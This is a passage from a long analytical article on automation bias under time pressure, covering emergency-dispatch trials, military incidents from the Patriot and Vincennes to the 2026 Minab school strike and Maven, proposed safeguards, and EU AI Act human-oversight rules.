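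The developers' own paper, *A Disaster Response System based on Human-Agent Collectives* (Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues, 2016), describes only one part of the system at work in Nepal, a program that combined reports from many people into a map. Volunteers marked populated areas on satellite images, and the program used their marks to find places missing from existing maps. The paper's entry in Britain's 2021 assessment of university research refers to "key components", in the plural, but does not name them. Rescue Global may also have used the planning software, but there is little evidence for this beyond SAPEA's description.

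Ramchurn and colleagues tested the planner in staged exercises, in which volunteers acted as responders and received their tasks by phone. The first version of the software sent instructions directly to the volunteers. In the second, a person at headquarters confirmed or changed each assignment before it was sent.

| | Direct from the software | Confirmed by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments sent | 51 | 39 |
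| Accepted by responders | 47% | 77% |
| Completed | 42% | 72% |

Responders in earlier trials had sometimes refused instructions because the software didn't account for how tired they were or whom they preferred to work with. A person at headquarters could consider such things. But the second version also showed each task on a map, while the first used only text, and this may explain part of the improvement. The results are also less certain than 90 independent decisions would be, because the same players answered many of the instructions.

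The exercises show how colleagues can change reliance in ways an experiment on one person at a screen would miss. Headquarters approved 39 of 45 assignments, most of which the software had proposed. Responders had good reason to accept more of them if the person approving them examined each one carefully. But if that person was too busy, responders may have mistaken the software's plan for a colleague's judgement and seen less need to check it themselves.

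## Case reports from military operations

Armed forces rarely publish controlled trials of AI advice in combat, so most evidence on how soldiers rely on machines in real danger comes from official inquiries and news reports about single incidents. In a good inquiry, investigators can trace an error from one person to the next, which was not possible in the dispatch trials. But nearly all of the reported incidents ended badly or almost did, which is usually why the public heard about them, so even a long list of incidents would not show how common such errors are.

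### Three incidents before modern AI

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's software had misclassified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The jet's flight path resembled such a missile's, and the battery received no signal identifying it as friendly. Britain's Ministry of Defence found in its 2004 inquiry that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and they lacked the communications equipment that would have given them a wider view of the air traffic. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed.

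The crew made a commission error, but it is harder to say they showed automation bias, which means failing to use available evidence and time. They had little of either, and they thought the missile was coming for them. The more important failures came earlier, and the inquiry criticised training that had focused on recognising threats in general rather than on identifying false alarms.

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* misread correct data from their ship's combat system, Aegis, and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf at the time. Aegis recordings show the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, and one reported a military code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. Once someone had called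 the plane an F-14, others interpreted later information to fit that belief. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role.

The display's design may have contributed. It showed the plane's altitude as a number but didn't show whether it was rising or falling, so a crew member had to remember earlier readings to tell that the plane was climbing. Acute stress impairs comparing readings from memory more than it impairs glancing at a gauge.

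In a similar incident in December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, the USS *Gettysburg*, fired at two American fighter jets over the Red Sea within about a minute and hit one, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. A legal officer elsewhere in the strike group gave the first clear warning after noticing a friendly marking on a contact that others were treating as an incoming missile.

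On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was in charge of a satellite early-warning centre south of Moscow when the system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently triggered it. Petrov later said he had reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new system. No official inquiry is public, so the story depends largely on interviews he gave after the Soviet Union collapsed.

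Petrov had no quick way to verify the warning, so he judged whether it was plausible. He later said he had been far from certain. His story is famous partly because he turned out to be right, but the same reasoning would have failed in a real attack with only a few missiles.

In all three incidents, people thought an attack might be minutes away, yet they treated their machines very differently. Danger alone therefore does not predict whether people will believe what a system shows them. Training seems to explain the Patriot crew's trust, and an early mistaken report explains much of what went wrong on the *Vincennes*.

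### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, as Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed for the broadcaster CNN. Their account rests on four unnamed people familiar with the episode. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, retells it in these steps:

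1. An analyst working for Special Operations Command questioned a chatbot, using intelligence related to the ship's manifest, or list of cargo.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.
4. The military sent up aircraft, and armed personnel prepared to board the ship. Two of the four sources described the preparations for boarding.
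5. Officials took a closer look at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation.

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon and the regional branch of Special Operations Command did not respond to its questions.

The analyst seems to have made a commission error. Pressure may not have contributed, since the published details do not show whether the analyst was rushed, tired or frightened. A war was under way, but people also accept chatbots' mistakes when they are not under stress.

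The second use of AI turned one person's over-reliance into a problem for many others. Officers who read a standard intelligence report normally assume that an analyst has weighed the sources, so they thought they were relying on a colleague. Researchers studying automation bias almost always tell participants when advice comes from a machine, so their experiments do not cover this situation. An AI label might not have made the officers more sceptical, since such a label made people more willing to change their answers in Glickman and Sharot's experiments. But with a label, the officers would at least have known which part of the report to check.

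The claim needed checking because very few ships carry nuclear components. If one ship in 10,000 did, and a chatbot recognised this cargo 99% of the time but also wrongly reported it for 1% of other ships, it would correctly flag 99 ships in a million and wrongly flag 9,999. Only about 1% of its warnings would be right. The odds for this ship may have been better, since the analyst probably had some reason to ask about it. Still, a source that is nearly always right can be wrong most of the times it reports something rare. Petrov doubted his satellites for a similar reason.

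Unlike the Patriot crew, the officials who stopped the operation had time to trace the report back to its sources, probably because intercepting a ship takes much longer than a minute. The prospect of boarding a Chinese vessel may also have made them more careful. Officials might never have checked an equally false report about something less dangerous, such as a truck or a warehouse, and CNN would then not have reported on it.

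### How a school stayed on a target list

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. President Trump blamed Iran in March, although an unnamed official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault.

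*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon investigated the strike but had not released its findings by 26 November. Much of the public account of the strike's causes therefore comes from unnamed officials.

The school's history is easier to establish. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, in the same compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, and adds that the school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.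 An image taken three months before the strike shows people standing in front of the building, according to Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026).

American databases still listed the site as military. In 2019, an analyst noticed that it had changed but recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. Other staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the record, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on Los Angeles Times reporting. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

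Old target data were not unusual. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some were 10 or 20 years old. The New York Times (2026) explains that intelligence officers are supposed to check old records against newer imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. There is also an optional procedure for testing the intelligence behind a target. Central Command, which ran the campaign, reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure.

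### What Maven did

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and other data on one screen. It can propose targets and help staff rank them and choose weapons, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it.

Officials told Bloomberg, whose investigation Torpey summarises, that military staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and that the software recommended it for the first day. Maven therefore does not seem to have found the site, but it gave priority to a wrong record. The officials said that some staff relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag outdated records or contradictions in the intelligence. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this.

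Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Software can work as intended and still encourage over-reliance if users think it checks something it doesn't.

At Minab, the planners had the right coordinates for the building on their list but were wrong about what the building was, so Maven's record at recognising objects has little bearing on this case. Air Force Times notes that Pentagon figures published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts.

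American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds or less. Staff had built the target lists in advance and many people worked on them at once, so this average does not show how long anyone had to review a target. But Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the attack left less time for additional confirmation.

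Fewer people were also available to object, because teams responsible for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90% across the Defense Department over several years. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no member of any of these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Faster software and fewer reviewers would both have increased the influence of the information in the record.

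### Did anyone see a warning?

Two accounts of the warnings point to different errors. In Bloomberg's account, officials described people who assumed that Maven would warn them about old data. If Maven gave no warning and they took that to mean the data were current, they made an omission error.

Three unnamed sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency". If the sources are right, the officials' error was under-reliance on the platform.

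Both accounts could be true. The warnings may have appeared in a different program, or the people who saw them may not have been those who later relied on Maven. Adding warnings would help prevent another such strike if staff never saw one, but not if officials chose to dismiss them.

The officials may also have seen the same warning so often that they stopped heeding it. If many records were years old, an alert about old data would have appeared for many targets that were still valid. For example, if 400 of 1,000 targets carried the warning and four of those 400 were no longer military, someone who ignored every warning would be right 99% of the time but would still approve all four mistaken strikes. The Copenhagen dispatchers had a similar problem with false alerts, but here a wrong decision to go ahead could kill over a hundred people. Neither account gives the number of warnings or how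 many proved justified.

The UN mission was harsher, concluding in a passage Torpey quotes that the United States struck the school "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". Knowingly accepting a risk is not automation bias, so this finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that staff simply trusted their software. However, different people in a long chain of decisions may have known different things.

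| Reported fact | Basis |
|---|---|
| The school had been separate from the base for years | Satellite images, a public website and maps |
| An analyst noted the change in an unconnected tool | Press accounts of the unreleased investigation |
| Officials ignored warnings for "expediency" | Three unnamed sources who spoke to CNN |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | Unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's review, speaking to Bloomberg |
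| Palantir was not to blame | A statement by the company |

### Human error, old data or speed

In March 2026, before most of these details emerged, Albergotti argued that the strike was a human failure. His sources, mainly former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, said that people had built the target list and that the site had probably been on it for a long time. Analysts had missed public information about the school and changes in satellite images. AI might well have caught the mistake, since even a simple internet search would have found the school.

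Much of this argument is consistent with the later reporting. The officials in Bloomberg's report named three failures, and two of them, bad intelligence and outdated images, could have happened without AI. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision, though that person could still have been subject to automation bias.

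Critics respond that focusing on whether AI made a mistake is too narrow. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI targeting systems amplify existing failures in the targeting process. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind a target, so mistakes will follow. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, said that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this type of error.

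Old data and weak checks can both be necessary for such a strike, as a simple calculation shows. Let *N* be the number of targets, *s* the share whose records are wrong and *c* the share of wrong records that reviewers catch. The expected number of mistaken strikes is

$$N \times s \times (1 - c)$$

Suppose 1% of records are wrong. With 100 targets a day and reviewers who catch 80% of the wrong records, the military makes a mistaken strike every five days on average. With 1,000 targets a day and reviewers who catch only 50%, it makes five a day, 25 times as many, although the quality of the data hasn't changed. If every record were correct, the same pace would cause no mistakes of this kind.

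The higher number of targets accounts for most of that increase, but part of it may be misleading, because a slower campaign against the same 1,000 targets would eventually have had the same number of wrong records to catch. American forces had struck 13,000 targets after a month, and by July their commander reportedly said that the list was mostly exhausted. Over the whole war, speed did harm mainly if it weakened the checks or if the next strikes happened before anyone could learn from the first mistake. Bloomberg's sources support the idea that speed weakened the checks. Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, but that was too late to help with targets that other units had already struck.

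The time pressure at Minab also differed from a dispatcher's, because the United States and Israel chose when to start the war, while a dispatcher must respond whenever someone calls about a dying relative. The two countries may have had good military reasons to strike many targets before Iran could respond. Time pressure may explain why nobody caught the mistake at the last moment, but it does not explain why the school's record hadn't been corrected earlier, since the school had been separate from the base for about a decade.

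### Changes since the strike

After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these features had already caught some anomalies. The Pentagon has also announced an initiative on AI agents, and some targeting experts hope that automatic comparison with public sources such as Google Maps will reveal other errors.

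These features address the failure that Bloomberg described, and software that had looked up the Minab site would probably have found the school. The features could also make omission errors more likely in other cases. Before the strike, some staff wrongly assumed that Maven checked for old data. Now that assumption is partly correct, so a target without a flag will look safer than before. If the software catches most outdated records, it will save lives even if people stop looking for the rest. It would help less where a school or clinic has no website, or where public maps have also become outdated during the war.

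### Lavender and the Israeli military's reply

The best-known reporting on AI targeting before the Iran war concerned Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that a system called Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that it at one point marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

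The officers said the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists after checking a sample and finding that about 90% of the people on them were militants. After that, they said, officers might spend about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, often just to confirm that the target was a man. They also described pressure from superiors to produce more targets.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the conditions of international law and Israeli directives.

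The two accounts conflict mainly over how people used the software. A program that cross-references sources can produce a list of suspects, whatever the army calls it. The military described what its rules require, while the officers described what they and their colleagues did, so quick checks could have been both common and against the rules. The officers had first-hand knowledge, but outsiders cannot tell whether these six people were typical of their units. Records showing when analysts opened and approved each file could settle the question, but the military has not published them.

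If the officers are right, their check was poorly suited to catching the errors. Suppose a list has 100 people, ten of them wrongly included, and one of those ten is a woman. A check that rejects women removes that one error and leaves nine in a list of 99, raising the share of correct names only from 90% to about 91%. The remaining errors are all men, so checking for longer would help only if the analyst examined something other than their sex.

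A lack of staff would not easily explain a 20-second check either. Spending 20 minutes on each of the 37,000 people would take about 12,300 hours, which 50 analysts working eight-hour shifts could complete in about a month. On these figures, the short check looks more like a decision about priorities than something the emergency made unavoidable, though the army might reply that it could not wait a month or that officers had other work.

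One of the officers said he relied on Lavender because everyone around him had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He thought stress had made people less reliable, and did not describe being too stressed to check the machine. Experiments have hardly studied this reason for relying on a machine. It is a rational reason to give the machine more weight if the machine is good, but a poor one if grief also makes people less interested in finding the machine's mistakes.

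### Successes and missing comparisons

The Patriot is one of the few systems whose failures and successes appear together in a public report. In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot batteries had engaged in 2003, all successfully or probably successfully. In the same war, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, the British Tornado and an American F/A-18, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Trust in the system looks safe if the two losses are compared with the number of sorties, but reckless if they are counted as two of the 11 targets that the batteries engaged.

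There is no such count for the AI systems of 2026. The military has not published how many of Maven's recommendations led to strikes on legitimate targets, or how many bad ones analysts rejected before anyone fired. Either number could be large. Shabibi (2026) argues in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence that Maven has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The rise in deaths does not by itself show that Maven caused it, because deaths can also rise when an army carries out more strikes or fights in more crowded places.

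Shabibi describes an early case that is hard to classify even though the outcome is known. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, the Maven software correctly detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected. If he was telling the truth, the fatal mistake was judging the people in the vehicle to be a threat. Without Maven, the commander might never have seen them. A study that counted wrong advice would not record this as a machine error, even though the detection led to the attack.

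It is also hard to know what the people behind the Minab strike would have done without AI. They might have attacked fewer sites on the first day and checked each one better, or they might have struck the school anyway, because the incorrect record was older than the software. Similar mistakes happened before. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people after intelligence officers mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency. The embassy had moved there three years earlier, but the databases meant to help prevent such attacks still had its old address.

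An army could make the comparison by asking analysts to judge a sample of old targets with and without Maven's recommendation, mixing in records that it knows to be outdated, and giving half of the analysts a wartime deadline. It could also investigate a random selection of strikes, including those that nobody complained about. Lewis told O'Connor that checking the result matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. An army that examines only its disasters cannot tell whether its analysts trust the software too much or too little, because cases where they wrongly ignored it may look like ordinary missed opportunities.

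## Safeguards and legal duties under time pressure

Most safeguards against automation bias require people to do something extra before they act on a machine's advice, such as answering a question or consulting a colleague. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, recommend building this kind of friction into software. But this takes seconds that people may not have in an emergency.

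| Safeguard | Closest evidence | Added time per decision | Did it vary the pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Swaroop and colleagues | 14 seconds with a timer, 3 without | Yes |
| Forced pauses and questions | Jovchevski and colleagues, an argument without an experiment | The length of the pause | No |
| Showing reasoning or confidence | Tatasciore and colleagues | None for reasoning, which sped people up | No |
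| Warning about known errors | Vicente and Matute | Almost none | No |
| Training with failures | McGuire and Bernkopf | None during the emergency | Stress, but no deadline |
| A second reviewer | Skitka's student crews | A second person's time | No |
| Protected time after the advice | Cao and colleagues | Whatever time is protected | Yes |

### Deciding first

Software can hide its advice until the person has recorded a judgement. The advice then cannot influence what the person looks for, and they have their own judgement to compare it with. In the alien-patient task, answering first lowered over-reliance under the timer from 59% to 44%, so people accepted wrong advice for about six fewer patients per 100.

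Answering before seeing the advice added 3 seconds per patient without a timer and 14 seconds with one. At the average speeds and scores, someone who answered first would treat about 22 patients in 20 minutes and earn 17 points, while someone who saw the advice first would treat 29 and earn 22. Answering first led to slightly better decisions, but not enough to make up for treating seven fewer patients. It therefore makes most sense where a wrong treatment does far more harm than a delay.

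Requiring people to decide before they see the software's advice can entrench a mistake, because people tend to stick to an answer they have already given. On an emergency call, it would also lose the time gained when the software detects a problem before the dispatcher does. The Copenhagen dispatchers barely used that time, but a centre that hid the alerts until dispatchers had decided would leave them no chance to use it.

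### Pauses, questions and reasons for doubt

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without looking at easily available contrary evidence. In the strong form, the person knows about that evidence and follows the machine anyway. They compare the weak form to negligence and attribute the strong form to excessive trust.

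They propose two tools, both aimed mainly at the strong kind. A "Reflection Machine" presents the person with questions before they act, such as why the system made this recommendation or what else could explain the symptoms. A "defeater" displays a reason to doubt the advice. Some cast doubt on the data behind the advice, while others give evidence for a different conclusion, such as blood values that fit another disease.

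Jovchevski and colleagues prefer defeaters that offer evidence for a different conclusion. I think a challenge to the data would often be more useful in an emergency. A warning that three of ten river gauges have stopped reporting takes a second or two to read, and it reveals a fault that a confident forecast would not show. A competing forecast would take longer to assess and might depend on the same broken gauges.

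It is also unclear why a defeater would correct strong automation bias. Someone with that bias has already seen contrary evidence and followed the machine, so more evidence may not change their mind. The paper argues that making a system's limits conspicuous brings trust down to a justified level. Vicente and Matute's experiments cast doubt on this, because in one, most participants noticed the AI's mistakes, yet the group still repeated many of them. Defeaters seem better suited to people who have not looked at the evidence.

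The paper is a philosophical argument, but it cites a 1992 flight simulation by Mosier and colleagues that offers a rough test of friction. An automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. A traditional checklist leaves more work to the pilot, which is a kind of friction. It probably also gave no wrong diagnosis to follow, so the difference cannot be attributed to friction alone.

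Whether a pause is worth its seconds depends on what the delay costs. Let *a* be the share of advice that is right, Δ*d* the extra share of wrong advice that people catch because of the pause, *L* the harm from following one wrong recommendation, *t* the length of the pause in seconds and *h* the harm that each second of delay does. If the pause does not make people overrule more right advice, it is worthwhile when

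$$(1 - a) \times \Delta d \times L > t \times h$$

Suppose the software is right 80% of the time, and a ten-second pause raises the share of errors that people catch from 20% to 50%. People would then catch 6 more errors per 100 recommendations, so the pause is worthwhile only if one uncaught error does more harm than a delay of about 167 seconds. Ten seconds would make little difference to the lower-priority patients in the Swedish trial, who waited a median of 45 minutes, but it might matter to a patient in cardiac arrest.

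Jovchevski and colleagues accept much of this objection. They recommend their tools for tasks "without stringent time pressures" and say that decisions made within seconds may leave little room for reflection. They reply that organisations can move the reflection to a stage when there is time for it. That would work for military planners who draw up a target list in advance. A dispatcher cannot reflect on a call before it comes in, but a dispatch centre can decide beforehand what to ask when an alert conflicts with what a caller says. Asking a prepared question about the patient's breathing takes a few seconds and also gives the dispatcher new information.

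Mandatory questions can turn into box-ticking, as the paper also notes. It suggests making them adaptive and unpredictable so that people have to think about each one. This would work poorly in an emergency, because unfamiliar questions take longer to read and answer. In the simulated cardiac emergency that Hou and colleagues mention, paramedics completed a well-rehearsed checklist even under high stress, which is a reason to keep the questions few and familiar.

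Organisations sometimes make it harder to reject the machine's advice than to accept it. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if staff have to justify only their rejections, they gradually become less willing to challenge the machine. At Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline, for example, screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close a case with a very high score but not to investigate it. This rule may be sensible if missing an abused child is the worse error. But on a busy shift, it makes agreeing with the machine the quickest way to finish a case.

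### Showing the reasoning or the confidence

A display that helps people check a recommendation can improve decisions without slowing them down. Tatasciore and colleagues had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 simulated missions, with software that recommended the better vehicle 75% of the time. For half of the missions, the screen also showed which environmental factors the software had used and how it predicted they would affect each vehicle. With this information, students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and felt less burdened.

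About half of the students also saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. This made no difference to their results overall, although they rejected more of the software's advice, both right and wrong, when it was less confident.

These effects can cancel out. Suppose 60 of 100 low-confidence recommendations are right. If the label leads people to reject an additional 15% of the 40 wrong ones, they avoid six errors. If it also leads them to reject an additional 10% of the 60 right ones, they make six new errors. The label has made them more suspicious without reducing their total errors.

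Earlier studies that Tatasciore and colleagues review had mixed results. Pilots who saw continually updated confidence information while dealing with ice on their aircraft were less prone to automation bias. However, many of them reported always rejecting low-confidence advice, which was a mistake whenever the advice was right. In two of the team's earlier experiments, showing more of the reasoning helped people accept right advice more than it helped them reject wrong advice. A study by Bhaskara and colleagues found that showing more of the reasoning increased automation bias.

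The vehicle task had a timer on the screen, but the experiment did not compare short time limits with long ones. Written explanations are probably less useful when people are rushed, since people judging hotel reviews became worse at using ChatGPT's explanations when they had a deadline. A picture of the relevant factors may be less affected than a paragraph, but only if people can understand it at a glance. Even a simple colour code may have little effect, as in the Swedish trial.

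### Warnings, accountability and training

A warning is the easiest safeguard to provide because people can read it before their shift. But warnings did not stop Skitka's students or Vicente and Matute's participants from following wrong advice. Wording that stressed the AI's errors helped somewhat.

General warnings may be weak because they do not specify when to check. A dispatch centre could, for instance, warn staff that the software tends to miss cardiac arrests when the caller says the patient is breathing normally. A dispatcher who hears those words has a reason to ask another question. Such a warning could backfire if it made people less careful on all other calls.

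Accountability can make people check more, depending on what they have to answer for. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, people made fewer of both kinds of error when they were accountable for accuracy or for their overall performance. Accountability for the tracking part of the task did not help. By the same logic, a dispatch centre that judges its staff mainly by how quickly they finish calls should not expect accountability to make them more careful.

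Training with failures lets people learn what a machine's errors look like while nothing is at stake. The Patriot crew in 2003 had no such practice with false alarms. The naval experiment by McGuire and Bernkopf offers some indirect support for this training. Participants practised with both AI partners while calm, and after the stress test they still relied less on the poor one. But no group went without the practice, and participants could have learned the difference during the later rounds instead.

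If the software fails in half of the training drills but in only 5% of real cases, staff may learn to reject good advice. Trainers could avoid this by telling staff how rare failures are in real use, or by mixing the failures into a much larger number of ordinary cases.

### A second reviewer

A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each wrongly approves 20% of a system's false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will approve only 4%, but the figure stays at 20% if the second simply agrees with the first. Requiring two approvals also blocks more true matches. If each reviewer independently rejects 5% of them, together they block almost 10%.

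Skitka's two-person student crews made as many errors as students working alone, so adding a second person who sees the same screen and the same aid may help very little. In the USS *Gettysburg* incident, the first clear warning came from an officer elsewhere in the strike group. This single case is consistent with the idea that a second reviewer should work from different information, or at least form an opinion before hearing the first reviewer's.

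Two reviewers can work at the same time, so a second review need not double the delay, but it does double the staff hours, and organisations often have nobody to spare in an emergency. A service could require the second review for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as an arrest or a military strike, and skip it when the worst outcome is an unnecessary ambulance trip.

### Time to reconsider

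A service could also guarantee people some time between seeing advice and having to act on it. Judging by the results of Cao and colleagues, this time would probably make people who have already answered more willing to change their minds. People who see the advice first could instead use the time to look for reasons to reject the advice.

People may not use extra time, since participants in the smaller experiment by Swaroop and colleagues kept hurrying after the timer was gone. Managers would need to permit slower work and also make it normal, for instance by changing how they measure performance.

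In the Swedish trial, the software's advice cut the median time to send an ambulance by 106 seconds. The service could use 30 seconds of that saving to discuss the model's choice with the nurses. Nobody has shown that this conversation would catch the model's errors, but the ambulance would still leave about 76 seconds earlier than it did without the software.

### What Article 14 asks of the person in charge

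The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on human oversight. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text as of 27 July 2026, requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it automatically, which the law calls automation bias.

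On its own, the awareness requirement resembles a general warning, and experiments suggest that such warnings give only partial protection. The article has other requirements, including that oversight measures suit the system's risks and context of use. A regulator could reasonably count a short deadline as part of that context. The article does not specify how much time an overseer must have, but it would be hard to call oversight effective if alerts arrived faster than anyone could read them.

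The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people in a crowd by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The word "separately" suggests that they should not just confirm each other's answer, but it is unclear from the article whether the second person may see the first one's decision.

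EU or national lawmakers can remove the two-person requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Time pressure is an obvious argument for doing so, since a few minutes' delay could lead to deaths when police are looking for an armed attacker. But the same urgency also makes a wrong identification more dangerous, because a false match could send armed officers after an innocent person.

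### Which emergency software counts as high-risk

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, as quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes software that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities, or triages emergency patients. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of what the Commission does and does not count as high-risk.

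| What the software does | How the Commission classifies it |
|---|---|
| Listens to a call and helps the call-taker spot a life-threatening emergency | High-risk |
| Alerts the call-taker to life-threatening calls waiting in a queue | High-risk |
| Recommends how to allocate crews during a wildfire | High-risk |
| Interprets flood or fire risk so that a commander can position crews in advance | On the list, but exempt |
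| Shows a commander where casualties are and their body temperature | On the list, but exempt |
| Transcribes a panicked caller and picks out keywords | Not on the list |
| Forecasts floods or fires with no link to dispatch | Not on the list |

The Copenhagen software closely matches the first example. The Swedish software also seems to be high-risk, since it helps decide which patient gets the next ambulance.

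The exemption for positioning crews in advance depends partly on human analysts and a commander, who must evaluate and confirm the software's work. Under the law, human checking is therefore both a required safeguard for high-risk systems and a reason for exempting other systems from the high-risk rules. An exemption is hard to justify on that basis if a commander has no time to question a flood assessment.

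Software outside the high-risk category can also mislead people in an emergency. A flood forecast based on the few gauges still working may influence where crews go, even if it has no formal link to dispatch. A transcript that leaves out "not" could change the meaning of a call. The call-taker, who can hear the caller, may catch the mistake, but a colleague who reads only the transcript cannot.

### What applies in December 2026

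Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by at least 16 months. Its stated reason is that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready.

| Provision | Start date |
|---|---|
| Duty to support staff's knowledge of AI | 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
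| Exception for urgent use (Article 46) | 2 August 2026 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) for listed uses, including emergency calls | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight for high-risk AI connected with certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

A dispatch centre that starts using call-listening software in December 2026 therefore has no duty under Article 14. It must take measures to support its staff's knowledge of AI, but the amended law explicitly does not require it to guarantee any particular level. Data-protection law also applies to the recordings and other personal data.

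If a supplier puts one unit of a model into service before the duties begin, later units of the same model count as old systems unless the design changes significantly. So a public dispatch centre could buy one of these later units in 2028 and still have until August 2030 to meet the requirements. In the meantime, the centre could follow Article 14 voluntarily and write its requirements into the purchase contract.

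The 2026 regulation also lets organisations that use AI process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. It particularly mentions systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as in the predictive-policing loop. An emergency service could use this power to compare how its software treats different ethnic groups, though the law does not require it to. Such an audit takes no time from people answering calls, and it can reveal patterns that no single call would show.

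### Using a system before anyone has approved it

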